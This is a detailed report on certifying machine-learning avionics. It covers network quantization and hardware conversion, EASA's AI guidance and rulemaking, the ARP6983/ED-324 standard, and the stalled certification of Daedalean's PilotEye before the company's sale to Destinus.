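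Quantization changes the network on purpose. Engineers replace its floating-point numbers with integers, often of 8 bits, which take up a quarter of the memory and which many chips process faster. For a value *x*, Cima and colleagues give

Q(x) = round(x / s) − z, with s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

where α and β are the ends of the range to cover, *n* is the number of bits and *z* shifts the zero point. The integer then stands for the value x′ = s · (Q(x) + z).

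Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1. With 8 bits and *z* = 0, the step *s* is 2/255, or about 0.0078. Two of the weights are 0.30 and −0.29, and their inputs are both 10, so the exact output is 3.0 − 2.9 = 0.1. Quantization turns the weights into 38 and −37, which stand for 0.298 and −0.290, and the output becomes 0.078. Each weight is off by less than 1%, but the output is off by 22%.

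One unusually large weight can make this much worse. If the layer also has a weight of 10 and engineers widen the range to ±10, the two small weights become 4 and −4, and their combined output is 0. If engineers keep the range at ±1, the small weights keep their precision, but the large one is reduced to about 1.

A real layer adds up many such products, and some of the errors cancel. For the runway extractor, engineers would have to check the reported uncertainties as well as the six runway parameters. The network outputs part of its uncertainty table as logarithms, so an error of 0.1 in one logarithm changes the underlying value by about 10%. That change affects both the pose filter and the out-of-distribution monitor.

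The values passed between layers are harder to quantize than the weights because they depend on the image. Dynamic quantization calculates a new range for each image, which takes time. Static quantization fixes the ranges in advance from a sample of images, so the sample has to be representative. Even then, an unusual image may produce values outside those ranges. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it. The network still loses some accuracy, but this happens before the developers test it.

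Pruning removes weights or whole filters that seem to contribute little, usually with more training afterwards. Cima and colleagues cite an experiment that removed about 30% of the operations from two image classifiers. The error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60% for one and from 6.96% to 6.94% for the other. These are averages, so they don't show whether the pruned networks misclassified images that the originals had classified correctly.

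### Carrying the evidence over or collecting it again

Developers can try to prove that a conversion preserves the properties they have already established, or they can verify those properties again on the inference platform. For the first strategy, let f̂ be the trained network and Tf̂ the converted one. If the two give identical outputs for every possible image, all the evidence carries over. A weaker condition is that their outputs differ by less than a small amount ε on every image. If the error measure *m* is a distance, such as the absolute error, then for an image *x* with the right answer *y*

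m(Tf̂(x), y) ≤ m(Tf̂(x), f̂(x)) + m(f̂(x), y) < ε + m(f̂(x), y)

The conversion therefore adds at most ε to the error. Developers could instead require that the outputs differ by less than ε on average, which would still limit the average error but not the error on any single image.

Cima and colleagues think engineers could prove that some of a compiler's steps leave the network's function unchanged, such as replacing 20 × 3 × 2 with 120 or merging two operations to avoid storing the intermediate result. They think engineers could also qualify the tool that performs these steps, which means providing evidence that the tool is reliable. Quantization and pruning, however, change the function. A proof covering the whole move from the learning environment to the aircraft hardware would also require knowing exactly what the learning environment computed. This is hard to establish because its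 drivers are often proprietary, and TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ source files in April 2021.

The second strategy avoids most of this. Developers run the labelled images through the converted network on the aircraft's hardware and calculate the average error there. This works because the usual generalization bounds depend on the data, the measured error and the family of networks, not on how the developers arrived at the weights. Developers still need assurance that the hardware executes the network correctly every time, because a test on the ground is weak evidence about a chip that behaves differently in the air.

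Cima and colleagues list three drawbacks of testing the network on the aircraft's hardware. The hardware may be too slow for large data sets, the mathematical bounds may have to be rederived for quantized or pruned networks, and the link back to training becomes less direct. The first two matter less if the guarantee comes from held-out images, as Balduzzi and colleagues recommend. At six images a second, the aircraft's computer would process a million test images in about two days, and Hoeffding's bound applies unchanged to a quantized network. Testing both the original and the quantized network on the same 10,000 images widens the bound only from 1.6 to 1.7 percentage points.

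The recommended approach combines the two strategies:

1. Do any quantization or pruning that needs extra training during the original training.
2. Test the trained network in the learning environment.
3. Analyse what each conversion step changes, mostly for traceability.
4. Verify on the inference platform whatever the developers can't carry over with enough confidence, such as the generalization guarantee.

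Developers should still compare the two versions' outputs image by image rather than by average score, because two versions that are each wrong on 2% of the images could be wrong on entirely different ones. Balduzzi and colleagues also call for repeating the analysis of failures, robustness and explainability on the converted network.

### Why graphics processors are hard to approve

Using GPUs in both environments would remove some of these differences, but Daedalean prefers FPGAs, for reasons it explains in Appendix B of CoDANN II. Cima and colleagues left the appendix out of the 2021 edition for confidentiality and added it in January 2024. The company's products then needed 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each camera, which required a modern high-end device.

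Two EASA documents set out what an applicant should show. *AMC 20-152A* (2020) covers complex electronic hardware, including commercial chips. *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) covers chips with several processing cores, which can delay one another when they share memory. Daedalean worked from a draft of AMC 20-193 and noted that GPUs might not strictly fall within its scope. Neither document is mandatory, but an applicant who chooses another method has to show an equivalent level of safety.

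| What EASA asks for | Daedalean's difficulty with GPUs |
|---|---|
| Data sheets, lists of known faults and notice of changes | Vendors treat much of this as a trade secret and may correct drivers without announcing it |
| A mature device, at levels A and B | Vendors replace their designs every few years |
| Evidence of reliability if the device operates outside its specified limits | Chips adjust their own voltage and speed, and two sold as the same product can differ in timing |
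| Assurance for microcode, the low-level program inside the chip | One AMD design has about 650 kilobytes of it, in binary form |
| Evidence that unused functions can't disturb the ones in use, at levels A and B | No vendor of a powerful enough device supplied the necessary information, even after Daedalean signed legal agreements |
| Programs assigned to cores at start-up and not moved later | GPUs distribute thousands of small tasks among their cores while running |
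| Documented settings and control over shared resources | Settings are often undocumented, and the GPU can compete with the CPU for memory |

Daedalean suggests several ways to reduce the multicore problems. All the cores in a group run the same small program on different pieces of data, so if an application uses only a few simple programs, engineers can measure their timing and model it reliably. They can also choose the fastest version of each operation when they build the system, instead of letting the software search for it in flight. Separate hardware outside the GPU could limit the GPU's access to memory. Daedalean concludes that meeting AMC 20-193 is "not infeasible, but it's a hard problem to solve".

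The appendix helps much less with the missing information, because the applicant's testing cannot replace a list of faults that only the vendor has. But this is only Daedalean's experience from 2021, and the company was explaining a choice it had already made. *Navigating Airworthiness Concerns with Deploying AI/ML Applications*, a 2024 survey, supports the general point that GPUs worsen the certification problems of multicore processors.

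The difficulty also depends on the assurance level. At level C, which Balduzzi and colleagues assigned to guidance for a pilot, EASA asks for only a limited set of its hardware objectives. Two of the hardest demands in the table apply only at levels A and B. A GPU might therefore be justifiable in an advisory system long before it is for autonomous landing.

### What the FAA project tested

Daedalean flew the VLS on a commercial GPU, despite its own objections to such hardware, because it lacked the time to prepare production equipment. Engineers used Apache TVM, an open-source compiler, to convert the networks from TensorFlow. They applied basic optimizations but didn't quantize or prune the networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues say the prototype didn't need either step to run in real time. The flights cast some doubt on that claim, because the slow computer ran the runway detector only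 once every 1.4 seconds.

Balduzzi and colleagues describe evaluating the converted networks on the development data to make sure they didn't differ significantly from the originals, but give no figures for this comparison. They also describe checks on execution time and memory, which are simpler for the VLS than for many programs because each component takes constant time and the system passes at most one selected runway to the extractor.

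The project tested the easiest kind of hardware change, from one GPU-based system to another with the same kind of arithmetic. It provides no evidence on how much accuracy the runway extractor would lose if engineers quantized it for an FPGA.

### Hardware and compilers designed for certification

Later work has focused on making the accelerator and its compiler easier to inspect. Flaherty (2023) describes a reference design by Intel and Daedalean that combines a Core i7 processor with Agilex FPGAs. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) presents a method for addressing the interference that can arise when general-purpose cores and accelerators share a platform. The method is meant to help applicants meet EASA's hardware and multicore objectives.

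Engineers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have worked on the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), an open-source FPGA design similar to one Daedalean uses. Its original compiler was part of TVM, software that Daedalean also used in the FAA project. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) consider TVM incompatible with aviation rules because it makes so many transformations that engineers struggle to trace them.

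The researchers wrote a replacement from scratch. It pads each table of numbers with zeros to fit the accelerator's block size, normally 16 by 16, then splits the table into blocks and encodes them for the chip. An engineer can check each stage's output before the next stage begins, and the fixed plan makes the running time easier to predict. They used it to run LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, on simulators of the accelerator.

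The researchers had to rearrange data between LeNet-5's layers by hand, even though it is far smaller than a runway detector. In *Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2026) automated that step and added support for layers too large for the chip's own memory, using the object detector YOLO-NAS as their test case. They chose 32-bit integers for the inputs and weights. These allow much finer steps than 8-bit integers, but the weights take up four times as much memory, so the network loses one of the main benefits of quantization.

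Lynx's product brochure *CoreSuite 2.0* (2025) advertises "certifiable safety-critical libraries" for graphics processors, including one that runs trained neural networks. Such libraries could replace some of the opaque software that Daedalean complained about, but an applicant would still need the manufacturer to provide the chip's fault lists and details of its microcode.

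## How did the studies shape EASA's guidance and the industry standards?

An applicant with a suitable chip and compiler still needs to know what evidence an authority will accept. EASA published draft guidance on this in April 2021, while CoDANN II was under way. The draft covered Level 1 applications, which assist a human. When EASA released the CoDANN II report, it said it had used "some findings from both CoDANN projects" in writing the draft.

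EASA didn't list the findings, but the W-shaped process was almost certainly one of them. The draft contained its steps, two of them under new names, and CoDANN II then adopted those names from the draft. Either partner could have come up with the term "learning assurance". EASA used it in its roadmap a month before CoDANN appeared, but the joint project had been running since July 2019.

### From a draft to a third issue

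EASA turned the draft into a concept paper. The first issue, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, has 174 pages, and the second, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, has 283. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue and invited comments until 12 August.

| Date | Publication | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Draft guidance | Level 1 |
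| December 2021 | Issue 1 | Level 1 |
| March 2024 | Issue 2 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| June 2026 | Proposed Issue 3 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) |

The guidance for Levels 2 and 3 came roughly two years later than EASA had planned in its roadmap, and the Level 3 guidance is still a proposal.

Several of the main challenges that EASA lists in Issue 2 match problems in the VLS studies. One is ensuring that data sets are correct, complete and representative. Another is the trade-off between model bias and variance, which show up as underfitting and overfitting. Daedalean's developers ran into both in their four training experiments. This doesn't prove that the studies influenced EASA, because any textbook on machine learning covers data quality and overfitting.

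EASA also wants applicants to ensure the absence of "unintended behaviour". This goes further than the FAA landing report, whose comparison with DO-178C offered no replacement for code coverage, which can expose functions that aren't in the requirements. Applicants still need a method for ensuring this absence.

Monitoring has changed more. In the VLS, the monitors judge one image or one estimate at a time. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests also asking how an applicant will detect falling performance and data drift, a gradual change in the inputs, after a system enters service. For example, if an operator starts flying to rainier airfields, rainy landings might rise from 2% to 20% of the total. A monitor that judges one image at a time would not detect this rise, because rain is within the operating conditions and the monitor should accept each rainy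 image. Records from the whole fleet would show the rise, and engineers could then recalculate the expected error.

The agency added much that CoDANN had barely covered or left out. In Issue 2, learning assurance takes up about 38 pages and human factors about 35. EASA also covers ethics, information security and the competence of the organisations that develop or use these systems. A separate chapter explains how the demands vary with risk.

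EASA applies the same principle to AI tools that organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification if people independently verify everything it produces, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output. This could affect how developers build their data sets. Human annotators marked the runways in Daedalean's data, and its developers inspected only a small random sample of each batch of labels. If an AI tool had marked the runways, checking a sample would probably not have been enough to avoid qualifying it.

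### How much weight does the guidance carry?

EASA calls the objectives in Issue 2 usable but not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. However, EASA can refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document in which it settles a particular question with an applicant. It has also said that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements that an authority sets for one project when the existing rules don't cover a novel feature. An applicant may therefore have to meet guidance that is otherwise formally optional.

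Knowing how to meet it is harder. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) found that regulatory guidelines on tools and methods are missing, so an applicant could do everything on the list and still disagree with the authority about whether the runway images were representative.

DO-178C also consists largely of objectives and leaves developers free to choose their methods, but developers and authorities have had decades to agree on what satisfies those objectives. For neural networks, they have few completed projects to refer to. EASA planned to fill in its means of compliance from certification projects, industry standards and its own research, especially the Machine Learning Application Approval project. That project studied generalization, robustness and the completeness of data, questions that Daedalean had been unable to settle for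 the VLS.

### The landing system as EASA's worked example

Daedalean's influence on Issue 2 is clearest in a 14-page example titled "Visual landing guidance system", whose heading names Daedalean and the CoDANN contract. It is the longest of the four examples for aircraft design and operations. The example on Boeing's automatic taxiing system, which also came out of an Innovation Partnership Contract, is about six pages long.

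EASA's classification of the pilot's version as Level 1A, for information without advice, is reasonable, but the two are hard to separate here. Showing a pilot that the aircraft is half a degree to the right of the centreline is close to advice to steer left. The classification also covers only how work is divided between human and machine, not how dangerous a mistake would be. Balduzzi and colleagues graded wrong guidance without a warning as a major failure even with a pilot in charge, so a Level 1A system can need more rigorous development than the label suggests.

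EASA says that the examples serve to verify that applicants can achieve the objectives, but that it has only partially applied the guidelines in them. The landing example covers detecting and tracking the runway, but leaves out the runway extractor and the pose converter, which produce the position that the pilot sees.

The measures in the example fit this narrower task. One of them is how well the predicted box overlaps the true one. Engineers usually calculate this as intersection over union, the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

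IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

In the earlier pinhole example, a runway 30 m wide appears 50 pixels wide from 3 km away. If the predicted box has the right height but is 52 pixels wide, its overlap with the true box is 50/52, or 96%, an excellent score for a detector. But a distance calculated from that width would be about 115 m too short. A high overlap shows that the system has found the runway, but it is little evidence that the system can guide an aircraft there.

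The example would be more useful if EASA extended it to the extractor, for which Balduzzi and colleagues have published errors, uncertainty estimates and a sample guarantee. Some answers would still be incomplete, because Daedalean had no independent test set and left the estimate of real operating frequencies to a later project.

### The proposed European rules

EASA is now turning the guidance into formal requirements under rulemaking task RMT.0742, "Artificial intelligence trustworthiness". In its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742*, EASA states that it will base the work on Issue 2 of the concept paper. This documents a link between the CoDANN projects and the rulemaking, but it doesn't show that the proposed text keeps any particular step of the W-shaped process.

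The task has four parts:

1. Propose a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation.
2. Develop generic means of compliance and guidance to go with it.
3. Adapt the rules for the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.
4. Adapt the rules for other domains, such as aerodromes.

Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that requirements from the Act reach aviation through aviation's own rules. EASA lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that it intends to amend, from initial airworthiness to drones and ground handling.

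EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it contains detailed specifications, with means of compliance and guidance. EASA presents the specifications as its response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. They apply to Level 1 and Level 2 systems and cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

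Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual domains. The comment period ran somewhat longer, closing in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

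A company seeking approval for a camera-based landing aid therefore can't yet rely on a finished rule. The first proposal is also very general. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade commentary, describes its requirements as technology-independent. EASA has good reason to keep them general, because they have to suit very different products. For example, the finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026 included a cockpit aid for comparing options and a program that analyses safety reports. But general requirements can't specify how accurately a network must locate a runway's threshold. Applicants will have to find such details in the means of compliance and industry standards, or agree them with EASA project by project.

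### The joint industry standard

Manufacturers, authorities and universities have been working on such a standard since 2019, in a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. SAE calls the document ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's title refers to products "implementing AI", while SAE's title refers more accurately to systems that use machine learning.

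The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which described what existing standards lacked and was published in the same month as EASA's draft guidance. It identified a problem similar to the one EASA described: engineers can't trace the details of a learned model back to the functions the aircraft needs.

Committee members from SAE International and EUROCAE described the seventh draft of their standard in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation for an FAA meeting. The draft makes learning assurance the core of a development process for airborne systems and air traffic management. The first issue will cover only supervised learning in models that don't adapt after training, up to design assurance level C in aircraft. The committee left human factors and information security out of this issue and set up separate groups to work on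 them. It plans to add techniques such as reinforcement learning in a second issue.

The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure these as a single unit. In the VLS, the four copies of the extractor and the software that crops and resizes their images could form one constituent, while the tracker and pose converter could remain conventional software under DO-178C. The boundary matters because it determines which parts need the new evidence, and because a fault in the cropping software can cause a wrong output even when the network works correctly.

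The level C limit would suit the VLS as a pilot's aid but exclude the autonomous version, whose guidance and monitoring need level A. An applicant might try to get round this by proposing a level C network with a separate cross-check. Existing practice sometimes lets engineers develop an item at a lower level than the function it serves, provided that an independent item protects against its errors. The case would depend on whether the network and the cross-check fail independently, and glare or a loss of satellite navigation could easily make both fail together. Cima and colleagues had also concluded that an outside monitor can't reduce the level that the network itself needs.

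Committee members describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. If "correct" means that errors stay below an agreed threshold, this is compatible with Cima and colleagues' treatment of the network as a sensor with an error rate, though it sounds stricter. The presenters also call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is too strong. At Vero Beach, the VLS reported wrong distances because the database had the wrong runway width, an error that no threshold for the network would have caught. The draft does keep the functional hazard analysis for the whole system, where engineers should look for such causes.

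It is unclear how much of this comes from CoDANN. Like EASA and Daedalean, committee members use the term "learning assurance" and place the learning steps between the system requirements and the conventional development of software and hardware. But the text of the presentation mentions neither CoDANN nor the W-shaped process, and both groups started from the same aviation standards, so they could have reached similar designs independently. There is better evidence that the committee influenced EASA, which wrote in Issue 2 that it would use the committee's standard to complete its means of compliance.

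SAE's first ballot on the draft, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation on 1 August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

### An alternative for the highest assurance level

Because of the level C limit, fully autonomous landing has no industry standard of its own. Paul and colleagues addressed level A in their July 2026 study for the FAA, basing their argument on the three overarching properties of intent, correctness and innocuity. They had first tried the approach on a level D system whose failure would have minor consequences. To find a harder case, they then compared four systems: one that locates an aircraft from camera images, two battery monitors, and one that aligns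 an aircraft with the runway after touchdown.

Paul and colleagues scored the candidates on nine weighted criteria. A working AI implementation, the complexity of the AI, the FAA's commercial interest and ease of publication each had a weight of 9. So did suitability for both Level 2 and Level 3 of EASA's classification, which shows that EASA's guidance has influenced American research. Safety criticality had a weight of 1, and the maturity of existing verification evidence had a weight of 0. These weights are sensible for researchers who want to develop a form of argument, but they mean that good evidence of safety was not a reason for choosing runway alignment.

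The hypothetical system has three cameras, on the nose and both wings. Neural networks estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and the flight management system and autopilot steer it. In one scenario a human can override the system, and in the other it works without a human. Paul and colleagues suggest that such a system could serve as a backup if the pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. The pilots could not override the system in that situation, so the safety case could not rely on the override.

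Paul and colleagues examined possible failures of the whole alignment system, the subsystems that perceive the runway, and the networks inside them. They turned the results into requirements, including one for the flight management system, which is outside the part that learns. This is a strength of the approach because the flight management system could, for instance, reject an estimate that moves the aircraft 10 m sideways between two images, whatever caused the network to produce it.

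The safety argument then has a branch for each property, and the applicant has to supply evidence for every premise in each branch. Much of that evidence would be the same as for learning assurance, but the applicant has to justify something different. Daedalean's lack of a test set is a missing step in the W-shaped process, whereas under the overarching properties it would be a weakness in the argument for correctness that the applicant could try to make up for with other evidence.

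This flexibility helps when a standard step doesn't suit a new technology, but it makes the reviewer's job harder. A reviewer can easily see that a test set is missing. Judging whether other evidence is an adequate substitute takes expertise in both machine learning and the aircraft, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree.

| | EASA's framework | ED-324/ARP6983 draft | Overarching properties |
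|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the applicant met the objectives for trustworthy AI? | Did developers build the learned part by a suitable process? | Does the product have the three properties? |
| Coverage | Levels 1 and 2, with Level 3 proposed | Supervised, non-adaptive models up to level C | Supervised neural networks, studied at levels D and A |
| Status | Guidance in use, first rules proposed | Listed as under development in EUROCAE's 2025 report | Research, not FAA policy |

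The three approaches could work together. An applicant could use ED-324 to produce evidence about the network, and then use that evidence in an argument from the overarching properties.

Paul and colleagues find the results promising but say the approach needs further work before it is robust and practical across different levels of criticality and autonomy. They assumed level A for research purposes and did not show that a real product would merit it. Changing the form of the argument also doesn't reduce the evidence needed to show correctness. The target for a catastrophic failure on a large aeroplane is still one in a billion flight hours, and an applicant would have to explain why three cameras pointed at the same wet, glaring runway wouldn't all give the system misleading images at once.

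## Has Daedalean certified a product built this way?

Daedalean and its American partner Avidyne sought approval for a product while EASA and the standards committee were still writing their guidance, but public evidence suggests they haven't obtained it. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an October 2025 article from the US pilots' association AOPA, reported that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. Later reports on the company mention no certificate, though checking the FAA's and EASA's certificate databases would settle the question.

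The product that came closest to approval, PilotEye, looks for other aircraft and doesn't guide landings.

### From landing guidance to traffic detection

Avidyne makes displays and navigation equipment for small aircraft, and one of its pilots flew the VLS in Florida. According to Aerospace Testing International, Avidyne's president, Dan Schwinn, visited Daedalean in Zurich in 2018, and the two companies formed a partnership in 2020. Avidyne (2021) announced PilotEye at an air show in July 2021. The first PilotEye systems were to cover visual positioning, traffic detection, hazard avoidance and landing guidance, and to help pilots choose a landing place in an emergency. Avidyne would certify and manufacture the equipment, and Daedalean would supply the neural networks.

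By May 2023, the product's description no longer included landing guidance. Avidyne's sales sheet *PilotEye™ A.I. Vision System* (2023) presents it as an aid to spotting airborne hazards. Three cameras cover 220°, and the results appear on an ordinary traffic display. Aerospace Testing International gives a detection range of 2 miles for a Cessna 172 and a few hundred yards for a small drone. A pilot flying at 120 knots would have about 26 seconds before meeting an aircraft approaching head-on at the same speed from 2 miles away, and four to five seconds before reaching a drone hovering 300 yards ahead.

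The companies publicly argue that pilots need traffic detection. Gliders, birds and many drones don't transmit their position, so the pilot has to spot them by eye. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025), a trade article that largely gives Daedalean's own account, calls traffic detection one of the company's most mature technologies.

The traffic detector's simpler design probably helped too. The VLS has much the same front end but also needs the runway extractor, the pose converter and a correct runway database, so an applicant has more to justify.

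Lower risk is a less convincing reason, since Cima and colleagues graded the worst failure of a traffic detector as hazardous, one step more severe than wrong landing advice. A hazardous failure would normally require level B, but PilotEye is aimed at level C. Daedalean may have argued that the pilot is still looking out of the window, but the public documents don't include the PilotEye safety assessment.

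Landing guidance stayed in Daedalean's plans. *Robust & Safe*, an undated company roadmap from after May 2022, lists a separate certification date for it. A caption in Warwick's *Daedalean Sets Up In U.S. As AI Avionics Move Toward Certification* describes the partners as certifying landing guidance and traffic detection together. But the only certification application that Daedalean itself describes is for traffic detection.

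The company also continued to test its landing technology in flight. AIN's *Daedalean*, an index of the magazine's coverage, lists tests of the visual landing system in an Eclipse 550 jet. In Scerri's *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (2025), Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, describes a 70-nautical-mile helicopter flight made with the equipment maker Moog. The helicopter flew without satellite navigation and used optical guidance to land. In those tests, a printed marker similar to a QR code identified the landing site. Finding a known pattern is much easier than judging the shape of an unfamiliar runway, so these flights add little to the evidence on the runway extractor.

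### The approval the companies applied for

Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate (STC), with EASA validating the work at the same time. An STC approves a change to an already certified aircraft type. The applicant must show that the aircraft still meets the rules with the new equipment installed, so the certificate applies only to the models it names. Future Transport-News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* reports that Avidyne applied for a comprehensive list of models.

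A technical standard order authorization confirms that a device meets the FAA's minimum performance standard for its kind and allows the maker to produce it. Installing the device in an aircraft requires a separate approval. Manufacturers often obtain both, as Avidyne (2022) did for new navigation display software. Public accounts of PilotEye mention only the STC.

The FAA also has a simpler approval route for non-required safety enhancing equipment, which it intended mainly for devices whose failure would have no more than a minor effect. PilotEye would be a poor fit because its design assurance level, C, corresponds to failures with a major effect. None of the accounts mentions an attempt to use this route.

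Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* says that the company follows the usual standards for the system, its software and its FPGA hardware, and explains that regulators treat missing evidence as work not done. An applicant for an STC therefore couldn't leave out the test set the way Daedalean did in the FAA project. Gouverneur told Scerri that the company now verifies its trained networks on a separate data set.

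Daedalean describes PilotEye as a step towards higher levels, and says that moving from level C to level A adds verification work but doesn't change the implementation. That sounds optimistic, because the applicant would need much stronger evidence about the network, and the draft industry standard stops at level C.

### How far the authorities had got

Daedalean's roadmap lists an EASA Certification Review Item in April 2022, along with an issue paper, the FAA's equivalent. An authority that opens either one is taking the project seriously but has not necessarily accepted the applicant's answer.

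The next milestones were audits, which the FAA normally conducts in four stages of involvement covering the plans, development, verification and final evidence. By June 2025, according to AIN, delegations from both authorities had made several week-long visits to Daedalean's offices and completed two of the four audits. AOPA reported that the third would start that summer.

If the PilotEye audits followed the usual order, the regulators had reviewed how Daedalean planned and developed the system but had not finished examining whether it works. An applicant would normally have to defend most of the evidence on generalization, test data and performance on the aircraft's hardware at the verification audit. Completing the first two audits is progress for the learning assurance process, since two authorities had examined it on an actual product, but it reveals little about the network's accuracy.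 The audit count comes from Daedalean, and neither the FAA nor EASA has published confirmation of it.

PilotEye has more data behind it than the VLS. Aerospace Testing International reports about 500 hours of recordings and 1.2 million images from 7,000 encounters with another aircraft, compared with runway photographs from roughly 370 landings for the VLS. Each encounter lasted 10 to 20 seconds, so the number of encounters is a better measure of independent evidence than the number of images. The magazine also states that such a system must work in more than 99% of cases. About 300 independent encounters without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence. But Daedalean arranged these encounters with a second aircraft as the target, so success in them is weaker evidence that the system would detect gliders, birds or drones.

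The applicant seems to have changed from Avidyne to Daedalean. In 2025, AIN and AOPA described Daedalean as the company working with the regulators, and AOPA mentioned Avidyne only as Daedalean's original partner on PilotEye. Daedalean's American subsidiary applied for the PilotEye trademark in July 2024, according to trademarkregistration.app's *PILOTEYE*. Neither company has publicly explained what happened to the partnership or to Avidyne's original application.

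### Announced dates and what happened

All the target dates come from the companies, some through trade reports such as Thurber's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022) and Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. The later targets include Ailumina Vista, a helicopter version of the traffic detector.

| Source and date | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Daedalean, after May 2022 | Traffic detection at level C in 2023 | Missed |
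| Daedalean, after May 2022 | Landing guidance at level C in 2023 | Missed, no application reported |
| Daedalean, after May 2022 | Landing guidance at level B, for emergency autoland, in 2024 | Missed, no application reported |
| Thurber, July 2022 | PilotEye in 2023 | Missed |
| Aerospace Testing International, May 2023 | PilotEye in 2023, with "some risk" | Missed |
| Warwick, undated, probably 2024 | PilotEye by the end of 2024 or early 2025 | Missed, two of four audits done by June 2025 |
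| AIN, June 2025 | PilotEye and Ailumina Vista by the end of 2025 | No approval announced |
| Scerri, August 2025 | First certification by the end of 2025 | No approval announced |

The last target was ambitious because the first two audits had taken up to three and a half years from the application, which left about six months for the other two, including the one on verification.

Schwinn blamed the risk of delay in 2023 on the novelty of the system. Gouverneur gave AOPA a fuller explanation, saying that nobody had begun a practical test of the new certification concepts before this project, and that the FAA and EASA were watching each other's progress to make sure they stayed aligned. His explanation is plausible because EASA published the first issue of its Level 1 guidance in the same month that Avidyne applied, and the industry standard was still unfinished four years later.

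Novelty doesn't fully explain the delays, though. The companies knew from the start that they were attempting something new, yet they repeatedly expected approval within about a year. Late hardware, incomplete evidence or the change of applicant might also have caused delays. Daedalean also replaced its chief executive in September 2024. The FAA and EASA haven't publicly explained the delays, so outsiders can't tell how much of the time went into settling the method and how much into getting the product ready.

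### The sale to Destinus

On 5 August 2025, the drone maker Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) gave the price as about $225 million in cash and stock. ASDNews reported the completion on 22 December, with a price of CHF 180 million, and Destinus (2026) issued its own release on 5 January.

Destinus started in 2021 with plans for hypersonic aircraft, then turned to uncrewed ones. Its Ruta cruise missile was already in use in Ukraine when it agreed to buy Daedalean, according to Warwick's *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean*. A spokesperson told AIN that the company was "fully focused" on uncrewed systems, "primarily for the defense sector and other applications".

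The two companies promised to continue civil work on pilot assistance, navigation and safety-critical autonomy. Their military plans are much more specific and, according to ASDNews, include navigation without satellite signals, seekers for interceptors and cruise missiles, and coordination of drone swarms. Gouverneur, who had led the certification effort as chief executive, became Destinus's chief military program officer. In the announcement, the companies named nobody to lead civil certification and gave no new date for PilotEye.

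Destinus still aims for certification. Its technology chief, Tim Moser, told Aerospace Testing International that the purchase would speed up plans to "develop, certify, and launch" uncrewed aircraft for both markets. Those plans are different from fitting the PilotEye traffic detector to light aircraft with a pilot on board, and they could go ahead without PilotEye.

Before the sale closed, Gouverneur argued that military markets, where products don't need civil certification, are good proving grounds for the company's technology. Military flights can expose faults in cameras, processors and software, and improvements can carry over to civil products. But these flights are much weaker evidence for a civil safety case, because thousands of hours on a cruise missile wouldn't show how often PilotEye misses a glider near a small airfield.

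The delay also affects the plan for autonomous flight. In *Situational Awareness for Co-piloting and Autonomous Flight Control* (2022), Daedalean expected regulators to require several years of service and several thousand flight hours before considering full autonomy. PilotEye was supposed to start building that record in 2023.

Reports from 2026 contain little about the civil programme. In January, Aerospace Testing International wrote that Daedalean develops "certified" technologies, but it named no certificate, and a caption in the same article says "certifiable". The completion announcement doesn't mention an approval either. Gouverneur had said that certification would be "practically writing history", so it would be strange to leave out an approval if Daedalean had just obtained one. In May, job adverts copied on Jobera's *Daedalean* page described the company as the AI and autonomy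 hub of a defence and aerospace group. They gave its team as more than 100, compared with more than 150 before the sale. Job adverts are weak evidence of a company's priorities, and the smaller number may only mean that some staff moved to other parts of Destinus.
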